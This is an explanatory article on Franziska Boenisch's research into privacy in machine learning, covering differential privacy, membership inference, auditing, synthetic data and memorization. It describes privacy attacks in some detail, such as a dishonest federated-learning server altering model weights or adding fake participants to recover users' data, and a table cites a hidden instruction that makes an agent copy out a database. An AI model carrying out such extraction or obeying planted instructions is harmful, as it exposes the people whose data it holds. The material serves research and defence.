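# Franziska Boenisch on privacy risks and trustworthy machine learning

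## Who is Franziska Boenisch, and what does she say about trustworthy AI?

Franziska Boenisch is a computer scientist at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research institute in the German state of Saarland. She studies privacy in machine learning, specifically how a trained model can expose its training data, why models retain that data, and how to protect each person who supplied some of it. She and her colleague Adam Dziedzic lead the SprintML Lab, whose name stands for secure, private, robust, interpretable and trustworthy machine learning.

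She studied at Freie Universität Berlin. The *Sitemap* of her personal website lists a bachelor's thesis on tracking honey bees and a 2019 master's thesis on differential privacy, a mathematical framework she used in much of her later work. According to CISPA, she took her doctorate at the same university and worked from 2019 to 2022 at Fraunhofer AISEC, an applied research institute for IT security. She then spent a postdoctoral year under Nicolas Papernot at the Vector Institute in Toronto. She joined CISPA on 1 September 2023. In *Our new Faculty*, she told Koltermann (2023) that she had expected to get such a post a year or two later.

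### Training data, membership inference and differential privacy

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. *Privacy4FMS*, CISPA's page for a research project that Boenisch leads, describes how today's large models, such as GPT, LLaMA and the image generator Stable Diffusion, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a vast, uncurated dataset, which makes it a general-purpose system, or foundation model. In adaptation, they or their customers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Personal data can enter at either stage. The pretraining data may include private messages, and a hospital that adapts a model for diagnosis will use patient records.

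The simplest thing an attacker can try to learn about such a model is whether a given example was in its training data. This is called membership inference. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the record. Attackers usually look for unusual confidence as a hint of membership, because a model fits its training examples somewhat better than new examples of the same kind.

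Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack of this sort can achieve. The US standards institute NIST introduces the idea with two questions: how many people live in Vermont, and how many people named Joe Near live in Vermont. By adding randomness to the computation, DP aims to allow answers that describe a population, like the first, and block those that reveal something about a person, like the second.

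Let M be a randomized computation, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains a certain person's data. M satisfies DP with privacy budget ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When DP protects the training of a model, M is the whole training procedure and the result is the finished model. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. If a result had a 10 percent chance without the person's data, it can have at most about a 27 percent chance with it. Since D and D′ can swap places, the chance also cannot fall below about 3.7 percent. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

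The same formula limits membership inference. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether a person's data was in the training set can become at most e/(1 + e), or 73 percent, sure at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection in the worst case. A claim that a model "uses differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of ε.

The blog post *Differential Privacy 101* works through a coin game that shows where the randomness comes in. A respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in secret. On heads she answers truthfully; on tails she flips again and answers yes or no according to the result. She says yes with probability 0.75 if the truth is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single answer proves anything about the person who gave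 it, but across thousands of respondents the researcher can correct for the coins. If 40 percent say yes, the true share is about 30 percent.

Privacy losses add up across computations on the same data, which is why ε is called a budget, as GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* explains. Two analyses, each at ε = 0.5, use up a budget of 1. A common relaxation adds a small term δ to the right-hand side of the formula. This allows a small probability of failure but makes Gaussian noise usable, as GovTech Singapore notes in its glossary.

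This noise blurs the information a model learns from, so the model usually predicts less well. Much of what Boenisch says in public about trustworthy AI concerns this loss of accuracy and who should bear it.

### What she means by trustworthy

Boenisch gives her fullest account of trustworthy AI in *A self-portrayal of GI Junior Fellow Franziska Boenisch*, an essay she wrote after the German Informatics Society (GI) named her a Junior Fellow in 2024. She treats privacy as one of several properties a trustworthy system needs, along with fairness, robustness and utility (how well the model does its job). The seminar on trustworthy machine learning that she taught in Berlin in 2022 covered a similar range of topics, including fairness, ethics, differential privacy, and attacks on a model's integrity and confidentiality.

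She gave a looser version in November 2025, when Koltermann (2025) interviewed her and Dziedzic for *Behind the Scenes of the European Hackathon Championship* about a student competition they had started. Machine learning is everywhere, she said, and the most important thing is that it "remains trustworthy". She added that researchers know that predictions are fair and not faulty and that "our data is handled carefully". This makes more sense as a list of conditions that a model ought to meet, because her own research contradicts it as a description of the models people use today. She also wanted students to learn to attack models and make them more robust.

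These aims conflict. "Guaranteeing privacy and making accurate predictions at the same time is incredibly difficult," she told Koltermann in 2023. The abstract of a July 2025 lecture, Freie Universität Berlin's *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Era of Large Foundation Models* (2025), presents DP as the leading framework for rigorous guarantees but also includes its drawbacks among the topics to be discussed. Her essay is less consistent. It opens with the goal of protecting people "without sacrificing performance" and later refers to the "inevitability of trade-offs" between privacy and a model's ability to generalize to new data. These statements are compatible only if the goal means wasting less performance for a given level of protection. That is roughly what she plans to work on next. She wants to use game theory to find the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions where no one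 can improve privacy, fairness or utility without reducing another of the three.

Boenisch thinks one source of waste is that engineers protect everyone alike. If a whole dataset has a single privacy budget, ε, either the most cautious person sets the level for all or someone gets less protection than they asked for. She proposes individualized privacy instead, which gives different data points different budgets. In 2023 she told Koltermann that this sets her research apart, because many applications define one level for an entire group, such as all the patients in a hospital, while she wants "to focus on individuals and their different needs". She became a Werner-von-Siemens Fellow in September 2025, an award that recognized this line of work. Koltermann (2025) reports in *CISPA-Faculty Dr. Franziska Boenisch appointed Werner-von-Siemens-Fellow* that she said on that occasion that privacy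 "is not an abstract concept but affects every person", and that protection in a diverse society should reflect its diversity.

### Leaks, open models and politics

Her strongest public statements also date from September 2025, when the European Research Council gave her about €1.5 million over five years to work on privacy in foundation models. She told Theobald (2025), in *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*, that trust in AI "is only possible with real data protection". She said many people already use these models as "the new Google" and ask them very personal questions. She considers a leak that nobody notices the worst case, because "anything that becomes public once stays public forever". She added that current methods are "not reliable at detecting and preventing data leaks".

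The point about permanence is hard to dispute, because nobody can replace a medical history the way a company can replace a stolen password. The verdict on current methods is too broad if it includes differential privacy, which provably limits leakage when engineers apply it correctly. Theobald relays a narrower complaint from her there, that existing protections tend to cover only one phase of training, such as adaptation, or else reduce the model's quality.

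She has said less about policy. In a May 2024 CISPA podcast, she objected that a handful of companies control the leading models. "We have to pay Open AI to be allowed to do research," she said (Koltermann, 2024, *Episode 32*). She considers open models an alternative, and her group has compared open and closed language models on privacy. Finding out why a model reproduces someone's data usually takes access to its internals, which open models provide to both researchers and attackers.

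Keeping pace with the state of the art is expensive, and Boenisch looks to politicians for support. She wants more experts to bring scientific results into politics, and funded blocks of time for scientists to do so without worrying about their next publication or grant. Such advice is needed, since the public still depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily, according to Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026), an issue brief for policymakers.

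In her most recent statement, a brief one at the close of the hackathon championship in July 2026, she said that bringing young researchers together would contribute to "the secure and responsible development of AI systems" (Koltermann, 2026, *Team from Sweden Takes the Title*). A web search found no statement by her on catastrophic risk from AI or on loss of control over it, although the group AI Safety Saarland hosted her for a talk on memorization in January 2026.

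### Do practitioners know about the risks?

Boenisch writes in her essay that awareness of privacy risks is low "even among ML practitioners", the people who design and build these systems. Her evidence is a survey she ran with Verena Battis, Nikolas Buchmann and Maija Poikela, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). The survey is now dated, since they collected the answers between July and October 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT.

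They began with a pilot study, in which 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students described, in their own words, the threats and countermeasures they knew of. They drew up a list of four attacks and 14 defences from the replies. For the main survey, they posted a link on Reddit, LinkedIn and their institutes' channels. It drew 1,471 clicks and 94 complete questionnaires. After removing students, they had 83 respondents, most working in Europe and 59 percent with one to three years' experience in machine learning.

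The main finding was low awareness, but the measure was relative. The authors combined 13 of the 18 items into an awareness score, on which 0 was the least aware person in the sample and 1 the most aware. The median score of 0.39 shows that more respondents were near the bottom of the group than near the top, which could also be true of a group of experts.

The plain counts are better evidence. Twenty-four percent of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks, even though the questionnaire explained each one. Most did not know differential privacy or homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. Ordinary measures such as access control and data sanitization were much better known, and up to half of the respondents had used them. This supports Boenisch's further claim that practitioners know privacy methods less well than security methods.

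The survey covers privacy attacks less thoroughly. Of the four attacks it lists, only model inversion clearly aims to recover information about training data. Poisoning corrupts the training data, evasion disguises an input so that the model misjudges it, and impersonation passes off one person's input as another's. The list does not include membership inference.

What went along with awareness, and what did not, is perhaps the more useful part:

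- Years of work with machine learning had the strongest link to the score, at a moderate correlation of 0.36. Academic degree and company size had no significant link.
- Respondents who developed their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones.
- Handling personal data made no significant difference. People who worked directly with such data averaged 0.35, and people whose data had nothing to do with individuals averaged 0.32.
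- About two thirds called securing their models important or very important, yet those who said so were no better informed than the rest.

Only 30 percent had learned about the subject at university. Among the 64 respondents in EU countries, most reported that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had not changed their machine learning work at all. Several did not know how to honour a person's right to have their data erased. One described the law's effect as having "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

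The survey's 83 volunteers are not a representative sample of the profession. Even with a random sample of that size, the 24 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and this sample was far from random. Boenisch and her co-authors expected that people already interested in the topic were more likely to finish the survey, since it was unpaid. If so, awareness in the wider field in 2020 was even lower than the survey found.

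There is little newer evidence on whether awareness is still low, so Boenisch's "to date" relies on answers that are six years old. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 industrial practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the field influences how they perceive threats. This is consistent with the earlier result but doesn't update it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still cites the 2021 study for the claim that awareness is low. In July 2026, a researcher preparing new interviews on the subject remarked in netidee's *Designing a study to ask AI practitioners about privacy risk* (2026) that the people who build these systems are seldom asked whether privacy attacks matter in practice.

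### Is memorization the right target?

Niloofar Mireshghallah of Carnegie Mellon University and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers focus too much on memorized training data and too little on the other ways people lose their privacy to language models. They do not single out Boenisch, but her research programme is the kind they criticize.

To make the case, they gathered papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and used the language model GPT-4.1 to select those on privacy in modern machine learning, which left 1,322. They then used the model to sort these papers by the kind of incident each might help prevent. In a sample of 50, its sorting matched a human check 96 percent of the time.

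| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leaks from the model | A model repeats a passage from its training data | 48.4% |
| Chats leak from the provider | A breach exposes stored conversations | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes | A chatbot works out where someone took a photo | 5.8% |
| An assistant or agent passes on private context | A hidden instruction makes an agent copy out a database | 2.0% |
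| A model gathers scattered public facts | A search agent finds the name of someone's pet, a common security question | 0.2% |

One of their examples of harm is an open database of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which security researchers found in January 2025. It held more than a million log lines, including chat histories. In another example, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable on the web after users pressed a share button. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented either leak, because the text came from the provider's storage or a published link, not from the model.

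The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples. The category for training data leaks includes differential privacy, machine unlearning and the theft of whole models, so the share of papers on memorization is well below 48.4 percent. The category for leaked chats includes federated learning, in which users keep their raw data and send only model updates, and Boenisch has attacked that method too. A count of papers also doesn't measure harm. A small share may mean that researchers have neglected a threat or that the threat is new. Useful search agents, for example, hardly existed for most of the decade the survey covers.

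The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Mireshghallah and Li call the verbatim repetition of pretraining data an overrated threat, because developers train on enormous, varied collections and show the model most items only a few times. They accept that memorization during adaptation is a real and understudied risk, because the datasets are smaller and the model passes over them more often. Boenisch works on both stages and disagrees with them about pretraining. Her project starts from studies in which models re-created individual data points from pretraining as well as from adaptation. Much therefore depends on how often models re-create data that is both private and rare, which cannot be determined by counting conference papers.

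Mireshghallah and Li also raise a difficulty for individualized privacy, though they do not discuss it by name. They cite research in which users misunderstood what chatbot companies do with their data, and believed, for example, that a paid subscription guarantees its security. Someone who believes that is poorly equipped to choose an ε. Someone else would have to explain the number in terms of consequences that people can judge, or choose it for them.

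## How can private training data leak, and how is leakage measured?

Federated learning appears to avoid leaks because no company collects the raw data. McMahan and Ramage (2017) presented it in *Federated Learning*, a post on Google's research blog. A phone downloads the current model, improves it with data stored on the phone, and sends back only a small update, which a server averages with updates from other phones. Google was then testing the method in Gboard, its Android keyboard.

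An update consists of either gradients, which give the change in each model parameter that would reduce the error, or parameter changes computed from those gradients. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) showed that an update can contain exact copies of a user's data.

### Recovering inputs from gradients

Consider one neuron in the first layer of a network, and suppose the layer is fully connected, so that every neuron receives every input. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

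z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If z is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise it outputs zero. Now let L be the model's error. A small increase in b raises z by the same amount, while a small increase in w₁ raises z by x₁ times that amount. When the neuron is active, the chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z and ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂z × x₁ = ∂L/∂b × x₁

The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input, so anyone who has both gradients can recover the input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the bias gradient is 0.3 and the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.5, the input was (0.6/0.3, 1.5/0.3), or (2, 5). This works whenever the bias gradient is not zero.

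Phones normally average the gradients over a batch of examples, which hides the individual inputs. Suppose the batch also contains the input (4, 1), whose bias gradient is 0.1 and whose weight gradients are therefore 0.4 and 0.1. The gradients now sum to 0.4 for the bias and (1.0, 1.6) for the weights. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum gives (2.5, 4), a blend that matches neither input. With 100 photographs in the batch, the result is usually a blur.

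The exception arises because the neuron outputs zero when z is negative, so an example that leaves z negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates the neuron, the gradient comes from that example alone, and division recovers the example exactly.

This happens by chance in ordinary models, but a dishonest server can make it happen more often because it supplies the model. Boenisch and colleagues altered the first layer's weights so that most inputs left a given neuron inactive. Different neurons then tended to respond to different examples, so the layer returned separate copies of many examples. In image models that begin with other kinds of layers, they also changed those layers so that the image passed through intact.

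The table gives the share of examples they recovered with zero error from a batch of 100, using 1,000 neurons.

| Dataset | Ordinary random weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 22% | 46% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25% | 65% |

More neurons and smaller batches helped the attacker. With 3,000 neurons, the ImageNet figure rose to 58 percent, and the attacker recovered every image in batches of 20 MNIST digits. The extraction took milliseconds. An earlier method, which searches for an input that would produce the observed gradient, took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor to produce an imperfect copy of one CIFAR10 image.

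When the researchers averaged 20 MNIST batches together, the attack's recovery rate fell from 54 percent to 2 percent. The attack can also weaken when phones train for several passes over their data before sending an update. Fully connected networks still leaked after five passes, but in a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the reconstruction error on ImageNet rose from 0.0014 after one pass to 139 after two.

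### Defeating secure aggregation with fake participants

Averaging protects users only if the server cannot read their individual updates before they are averaged. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Google described it in 2017 but had not yet put it into production. Engineers can combine it with distributed differential privacy, in which each user adds a small amount of noise and the combined noise is large enough to protect everyone.

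In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues got around both protections without breaking any cryptography. The server decides who takes part in each round, so it can select one real user and fill the other places with fake devices it controls. The fake devices send zeros, so the sum is the real user's update.

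The shared noise fails for the same reason. In a round of 100 users, each user adds only 1/99 of the noise variance they would need to protect themselves alone, so their noise is about a tenth as strong, and the fake devices add none. Altered weights weaken the protection further because the same example can appear at up to 70 of 1,000 neurons, and averaging these noisy copies cancels some of the noise.

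The researchers tested this in a simulated round with 50 participants who held 20 images each. When every participant except the target was fake, the server could isolate 87 percent of the target's images according to the paper's table, or 95 percent according to its text. The share fell to 40 percent with ten genuine participants and to zero with 40. Noise left some of the isolated images unrecognizable.

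Fake participants are possible in practice. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers had already put 189 of them into Gboard's live training for a study. Users could protect themselves by each adding the full amount of noise, but this would make the model much less accurate. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents a reconstruction attack against even this defense. Such an attack can succeed only if the privacy budget is large or the implementation differs from the theory.

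### Dishonest servers, detection and current defences

Both attacks in their full form require a server that cheats, and companies do not promise protection against that. Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (2023) limits its guarantee to an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Boenisch and colleagues reply that federated learning should protect users from the company running the server, or from a rogue employee. Their reply is strong for plain federated learning, where the server recovered about a fifth of the ImageNet batch without altering anything. The objection does hold for the hardened version, because an honest server would not fill a round with fake participants, as that attack requires.

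Boenisch and colleagues argue that users who suspect a model has been altered could not be certain of it. The altered weights for CIFAR10 and ImageNet have almost the same distribution as ordinary random ones, each phone takes part too rarely for its user to track how the model changes, and nobody can check updates computed from other people's private data. A server can also attack a few users in a few rounds and train normally the rest of the time.

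That argument sets too high a standard, because a phone could withhold its update on suspicion alone. Before sending anything, it could use its own data to calculate what share of the responding neurons respond to exactly one picture. In the paper's test on a batch of 100 ImageNet pictures, that share was 51 percent under the altered weights and 4 percent under ordinary weights. The harder problem is that the company running the server usually also writes the phone's software. Other defences, including *OASIS* (2023), try to weaken active reconstruction attacks instead of detecting them.

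Industry has since worked on ways to check the server's behaviour. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, still listed verifying privacy guarantees on the server among the key challenges. A newer Google system, confidential federated analytics, addresses this challenge with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove what code they run. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, phones encrypt their data, and a central ledger releases the decryption keys only to processing steps that the phones have approved. These steps include adding differentially private noise.

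InfoQ (2025) reports that Google uses the system to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages, and that outsiders can inspect the privacy-relevant server software. This is much closer to what Boenisch and colleagues recommended, which included trusted hardware and open-source code. However, finding common words is simpler than training a model, and the researchers warned that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from such hardware by observing its physical behaviour.

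### Google's changing description of federated learning

Boenisch writes in her 2024 fellowship essay that Google revised its official stance after she presented her findings there, "shifting from describing it as privacy-preserving to framing it as data minimizing". Data minimization means that a company collects less, but what it does collect or publish can still expose people, so it does not guarantee privacy.

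Google's texts broadly match the change she describes. In 2017, McMahan and Ramage wrote that federated learning brought its benefits "all while ensuring privacy". In February 2022, two months after the first attack paper appeared, McMahan and Thakurta described the basic method more modestly in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, as a way to train without storing the raw data in the cloud. By March 2023, Google Research was calling data minimization "an important privacy principle behind federated learning". That June, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) used "fully privacy preserving" for a goal Google hoped to reach by combining several technologies.

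Boenisch herself claims that her talk caused the change, but she gives no date for it. Google had been developing secure aggregation since at least 2017, which suggests that its engineers already knew the basic method was not enough. Her January 2023 follow-up paper describes data minimization as a common selling point of federated learning, so the phrase was in use before Google's March post.

### Membership inference on language models

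An outsider who has only the finished model cannot see gradients, so the usual test of leakage is membership inference. Early studies reported good results on large language models. But many compared training texts with texts written after the model's cut-off date, so an attack could score well by recognizing newer language.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much more careful test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The 16 authors include Boenisch, Dziedzic and Niloofar Mireshghallah, who has criticized the field's focus on memorization.

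The researchers used an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, similar to the target, on random halves of a dataset, so that each example is in the training data of about half of them. For any example, the attacker can then check whether the target's error resembles that of the models trained on it or that of the other models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. Earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000 texts.

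They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random outside example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset matched to the model's size, the attack beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. Against the largest model, it scored only 0.553, although risk did not fall steadily with size.

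Several things affected the outcome:

- **Repetition.** A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset, and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes.
- **Timing and length.** Examples that the model saw late in training were easier to identify, and so, often, were longer ones.
- **Chance.** For many examples the verdict could flip with the order of the training data.
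- **Number of reference models.** Doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so more computing power for the same attack would have helped little.

These averages are reassuring for typical web text in a single-pass training run, but less so for adaptation, because repetition raises the risk. The models were also far smaller than today's leading systems, and a few people may still be easy to identify even when the average is moderate.

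The study also distinguishes learning that a text was in the training data from extracting that text, two kinds of leak that people often treat as one. Of the 1,000 examples that the attack ranked as the likeliest members for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Yet the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest one. Someone can therefore detect that a text was used in training without being able to extract it, so a test for one risk is a poor substitute for a test for the other.

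### Auditing a finished model

Few auditors can train thousands of models. Auditors also need outside examples of exactly the same kind as the training data, which are hard to find after training. They can instead plant artificial test strings, called canaries, in the data before training. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed canaries that reveal leakage far better than earlier ones, but this method can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

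Rossi, Marek and colleagues, including Boenisch, found in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) that some strings already in the data can serve as canaries. Code repositories and forums contain many random strings with a known format, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes computed from files). An auditor can generate any number of new strings by the same rule. The new strings were as likely to appear in the training data as the real ones, so if a model responds differently to the real strings, it was probably trained on them.

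The researchers tested whether a model had trained on a whole collection of documents. They took 100 real strings from the collection, generated 127 alternatives for each, and combined several membership inference scores to rank each real string among its alternatives. If the model never saw the collection, the real strings should be spread evenly through the rankings. A statistical test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce rankings at least as uneven as those observed.

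They tried it on three Pythia models and one OLMo model, whose training data is public. With a threshold of 0.01, the test flagged all 31 combinations of model and training collection, and none of the seven combinations with unseen data. Seven is too few to establish a low rate of false accusations, which would matter in a copyright case. The Stack Exchange result also deserves some caution because, for the largest Pythia model, no single attack exceeded an AUC of 0.51 on that collection, yet the combined test returned a value of 0.0001. The controls reported beside it cover GitHub and the dataset as a whole, but not Stack Exchange separately. Small errors matter too, since alternatives with the wrong capitalization produced false positives.

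The same strings can test a claim of differential privacy. Suppose an auditor mixes each real string with c − 1 alternatives and picks the one that the model seems to know best. If training satisfied DP with budget ε, and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one string, the chance of a correct pick is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates and ε = 1, this is again 73 percent. With 32 candidates it is about 8 percent, compared with 3 percent for random guessing. For 197 strings, the auditor should get at most about 16 right on average. If the auditor gets 60 right, the claim of ε = 1 is almost certainly false.

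Rossi and colleagues tried this on Pythia models they had adapted with DP themselves, because they found no openly available language model pretrained with DP. At large values of ε, the audit detected more of the leakage with 8 or 32 candidates than with two, while at small values fewer candidates worked better. The audit needs no retraining, but it has not yet exposed a false claim about someone else's model. It gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a model that passes may still leak in ways the attack missed.

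### Measuring risk in synthetic data

Organizations sometimes avoid sharing real records by training a model on them and releasing artificial records that it generates. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, built an open-source tool, Anonymeter, to check how well this protects people. Boenisch was a co-author. The tool measures the three risks that European data protection regulators use to judge whether data is truly anonymous:

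- **Singling out** means finding a combination of attributes that only one person in the original data has, such as a man of 65 in a certain postal area who has had four heart attacks. The tool looks for combinations that are unique in the synthetic data and checks whether they are also unique in the original.
- **Linking** means matching records about the same person. An attacker might hold one table with gender and postal code and another with age and heart attacks, and use similar synthetic records to join them.
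- **Inferring** means guessing an unknown attribute, such as the number of heart attacks, from attributes the attacker already knows.

A correct guess does not always mean a leak. If the synthetic data reflects a real link between age and heart disease, an attacker can make good guesses about people who were never in the original data. The tool therefore keeps some real records out of the generator's training and attacks them as well. If r_train is the success rate against training records and r_control the rate against the records held out, the risk is

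R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control)

If the attacker is right about 90 of 100 training records and 80 of 100 held-out records, R is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which means the attacker gained half of the possible improvement. The tool also discards any attack that does no better than random guessing, so that a badly designed attack is not mistaken for proof of safety.

The measured risk rose in proportion to the leaks the researchers deliberately inserted. Synthetic data was least vulnerable to linking, and training the generator with differential privacy generally lowered the risks. More useful synthetic data tended to carry more risk. *FEST* (2025), a later framework for evaluating synthetic tables, adopted all three attacks.

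Anonymeter normally chooses its targets at random, so its score measures the average risk to people in a dataset. Someone with a rare disease may face a much higher risk, and an organization would have to run the attacks on such people specifically to measure it.

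## Why do models memorize training data, and can it be removed?

A successful attack is evidence that a model has retained something about its training data, but it does not show why. To study the causes, Boenisch and her colleagues needed a score for how strongly a model has memorized each example.

For models that predict labels, Vitaly Feldman had supplied a definition in 2020. Train many models f on a dataset that contains an example x with label y, train many models g on the same data without it, and compare how often each group gives that label:

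memorization = Pr[f(x) = y] − Pr[g(x) = y]

Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". If 90 percent of the models trained on it answer "cat" and 5 percent of the models trained without it do, the score is 0.85. Nothing else in the data would lead a model to that answer, so a model that gives it must have memorized the photograph.

### Measuring memorization without labels

In self-supervised learning, an encoder learns without labels. It turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which people later use for many tasks. Some training methods make the encoder help reconstruct hidden patches of an image, while others make it tell images apart.

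Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, a paper Boenisch co-authored, built a definition on what these methods have in common. All of them lead the encoder to represent altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, in similar ways. The score, called SSLMem, takes four steps:

1. Train encoders f on data that includes image x, and encoders g on the same data without it.
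2. Make random altered copies of x, called x′ and x″.
3. Measure the distance d between the representations of the two copies, and average it over many copies and encoders.
4. Subtract the average for f from the average for g.

m(x) = E[d(g(x′), g(x″))] − E[d(f(x′), f(x″))]

Here E stands for the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encoders trained on an odd photograph place its copies 0.3 apart, and encoders that never saw it place them 0.9 apart. Its score is the difference, 0.6. If an ordinary photograph's copies are 0.3 apart with training on it and 0.35 apart without, its score is only 0.05. The encoder handles both photographs equally well, but it had to train on the odd one to do so.

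Training separate encoders for every image would take far too much computation, so Wang and colleagues compared two encoders trained on the same 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR10, plus another 5,000 unique to each. On a memorization scale from −1 to 1, the images used to train only one of the encoders, f, averaged 0.307, and the shared images averaged about zero. Images used to train neither encoder averaged 0.10, although one would expect zero there too, so the score probably picks up something besides memorization.

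Atypical images had the highest memorization scores. An encoder can learn to represent an ordinary picture of a car from the many pictures like it, but an outlier has no similar images to learn from, so the encoder handles it well only after training on it. The images memorized by different self-supervised methods overlapped more with one another than with those memorized in supervised learning.

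### Does a model need to memorize?

Wang and colleagues next retrained an encoder without its most memorized training images and compared it with one retrained without the same number of randomly chosen images. They measured accuracy by training a simple classifier on each encoder's representations. The table gives the results for an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Later task | Nothing removed | 20,000 random images removed | 20,000 most memorized removed |
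|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 59.0% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| Flower102 (flowers) | 60.1% | 55.3% | 51.5% |

Removing the memorized images lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points more than removing random ones, even on tasks with different kinds of pictures. The same pattern held for outlining objects and estimating depth. The figures in the first column are less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 60.4 percent on ImageNet for an encoder of the same type trained with the same method.

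Boenisch's claim that trade-offs between privacy and generalization are inevitable is based largely on these results. But the experiment removed entire pictures, so the encoder also lost whatever it could have learned from them about rare kinds of objects in general. The experiment measured how useful atypical examples are, not how much an encoder must retain about each one.

Two other experiments reduced memorization without removing images. In one, penalizing the model for representing altered copies of an image too similarly lowered both memorization and accuracy. In the other, training with differential privacy at ε = 8 cut the average memorization score from 0.307 to 0.107, while accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 69 to 34 percent. Both results fit Boenisch's view, but neither isolates the effect of memorization, because the penalty works against the similarity that training is meant to produce,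 and the noise in private training obscures common patterns as well as rare ones.

In the same paper, however, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes over the data while memorization kept rising, so at least some of the memorization brought no measurable benefit. A high score is also not the same as a leak, since Hayes and colleagues detected training texts that they could not extract.

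### Where memorization sits in an encoder

If a few parts of a network held the memorized data, engineers could remove them and keep the rest. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts by applying a version of SSLMem after each layer. In a small network trained on CIFAR10, the score rose from 0.091 after the first layer to 0.308 after the eighth, in steps of about 0.03. Deeper layers had higher scores mainly because memorization accumulated from layer to layer.

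For single neurons, or channels in convolutional networks, they used a second score, UnitMem. Let a be the neuron's average response to copies of the training image that excites it most, and b its average response to all other images. The score is

(a − b) / (a + b)

A neuron with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would score 0.8. High-scoring neurons appeared throughout the encoders, even in the first layer. In a comparable supervised network, neurons in the later layers responded more to whole classes than to individual images.

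When Wang and colleagues removed these neurons by switching off the highest-scoring tenth of the network, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 70 to 49 percent. It fell to 57 percent when they switched off a random tenth, and to 63 percent when they switched off the lowest-scoring tenth. For these encoders, the 21-point loss is hard to reconcile with Boenisch's 2024 essay, which describes pruning the memorizing neurons as "a practical pathway to enhancing privacy" in self-supervised models.

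### Wrong captions and mismatched data

The trade-off looks different in models that learn from captioned images. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) adapted the definition of memorization to such pairs in *Captured by Captions*. They take the similarity between an image and its caption, then subtract the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. Their memorization score, CLIPMem, is this result for a model trained on the pair minus the result for a model trained without it.

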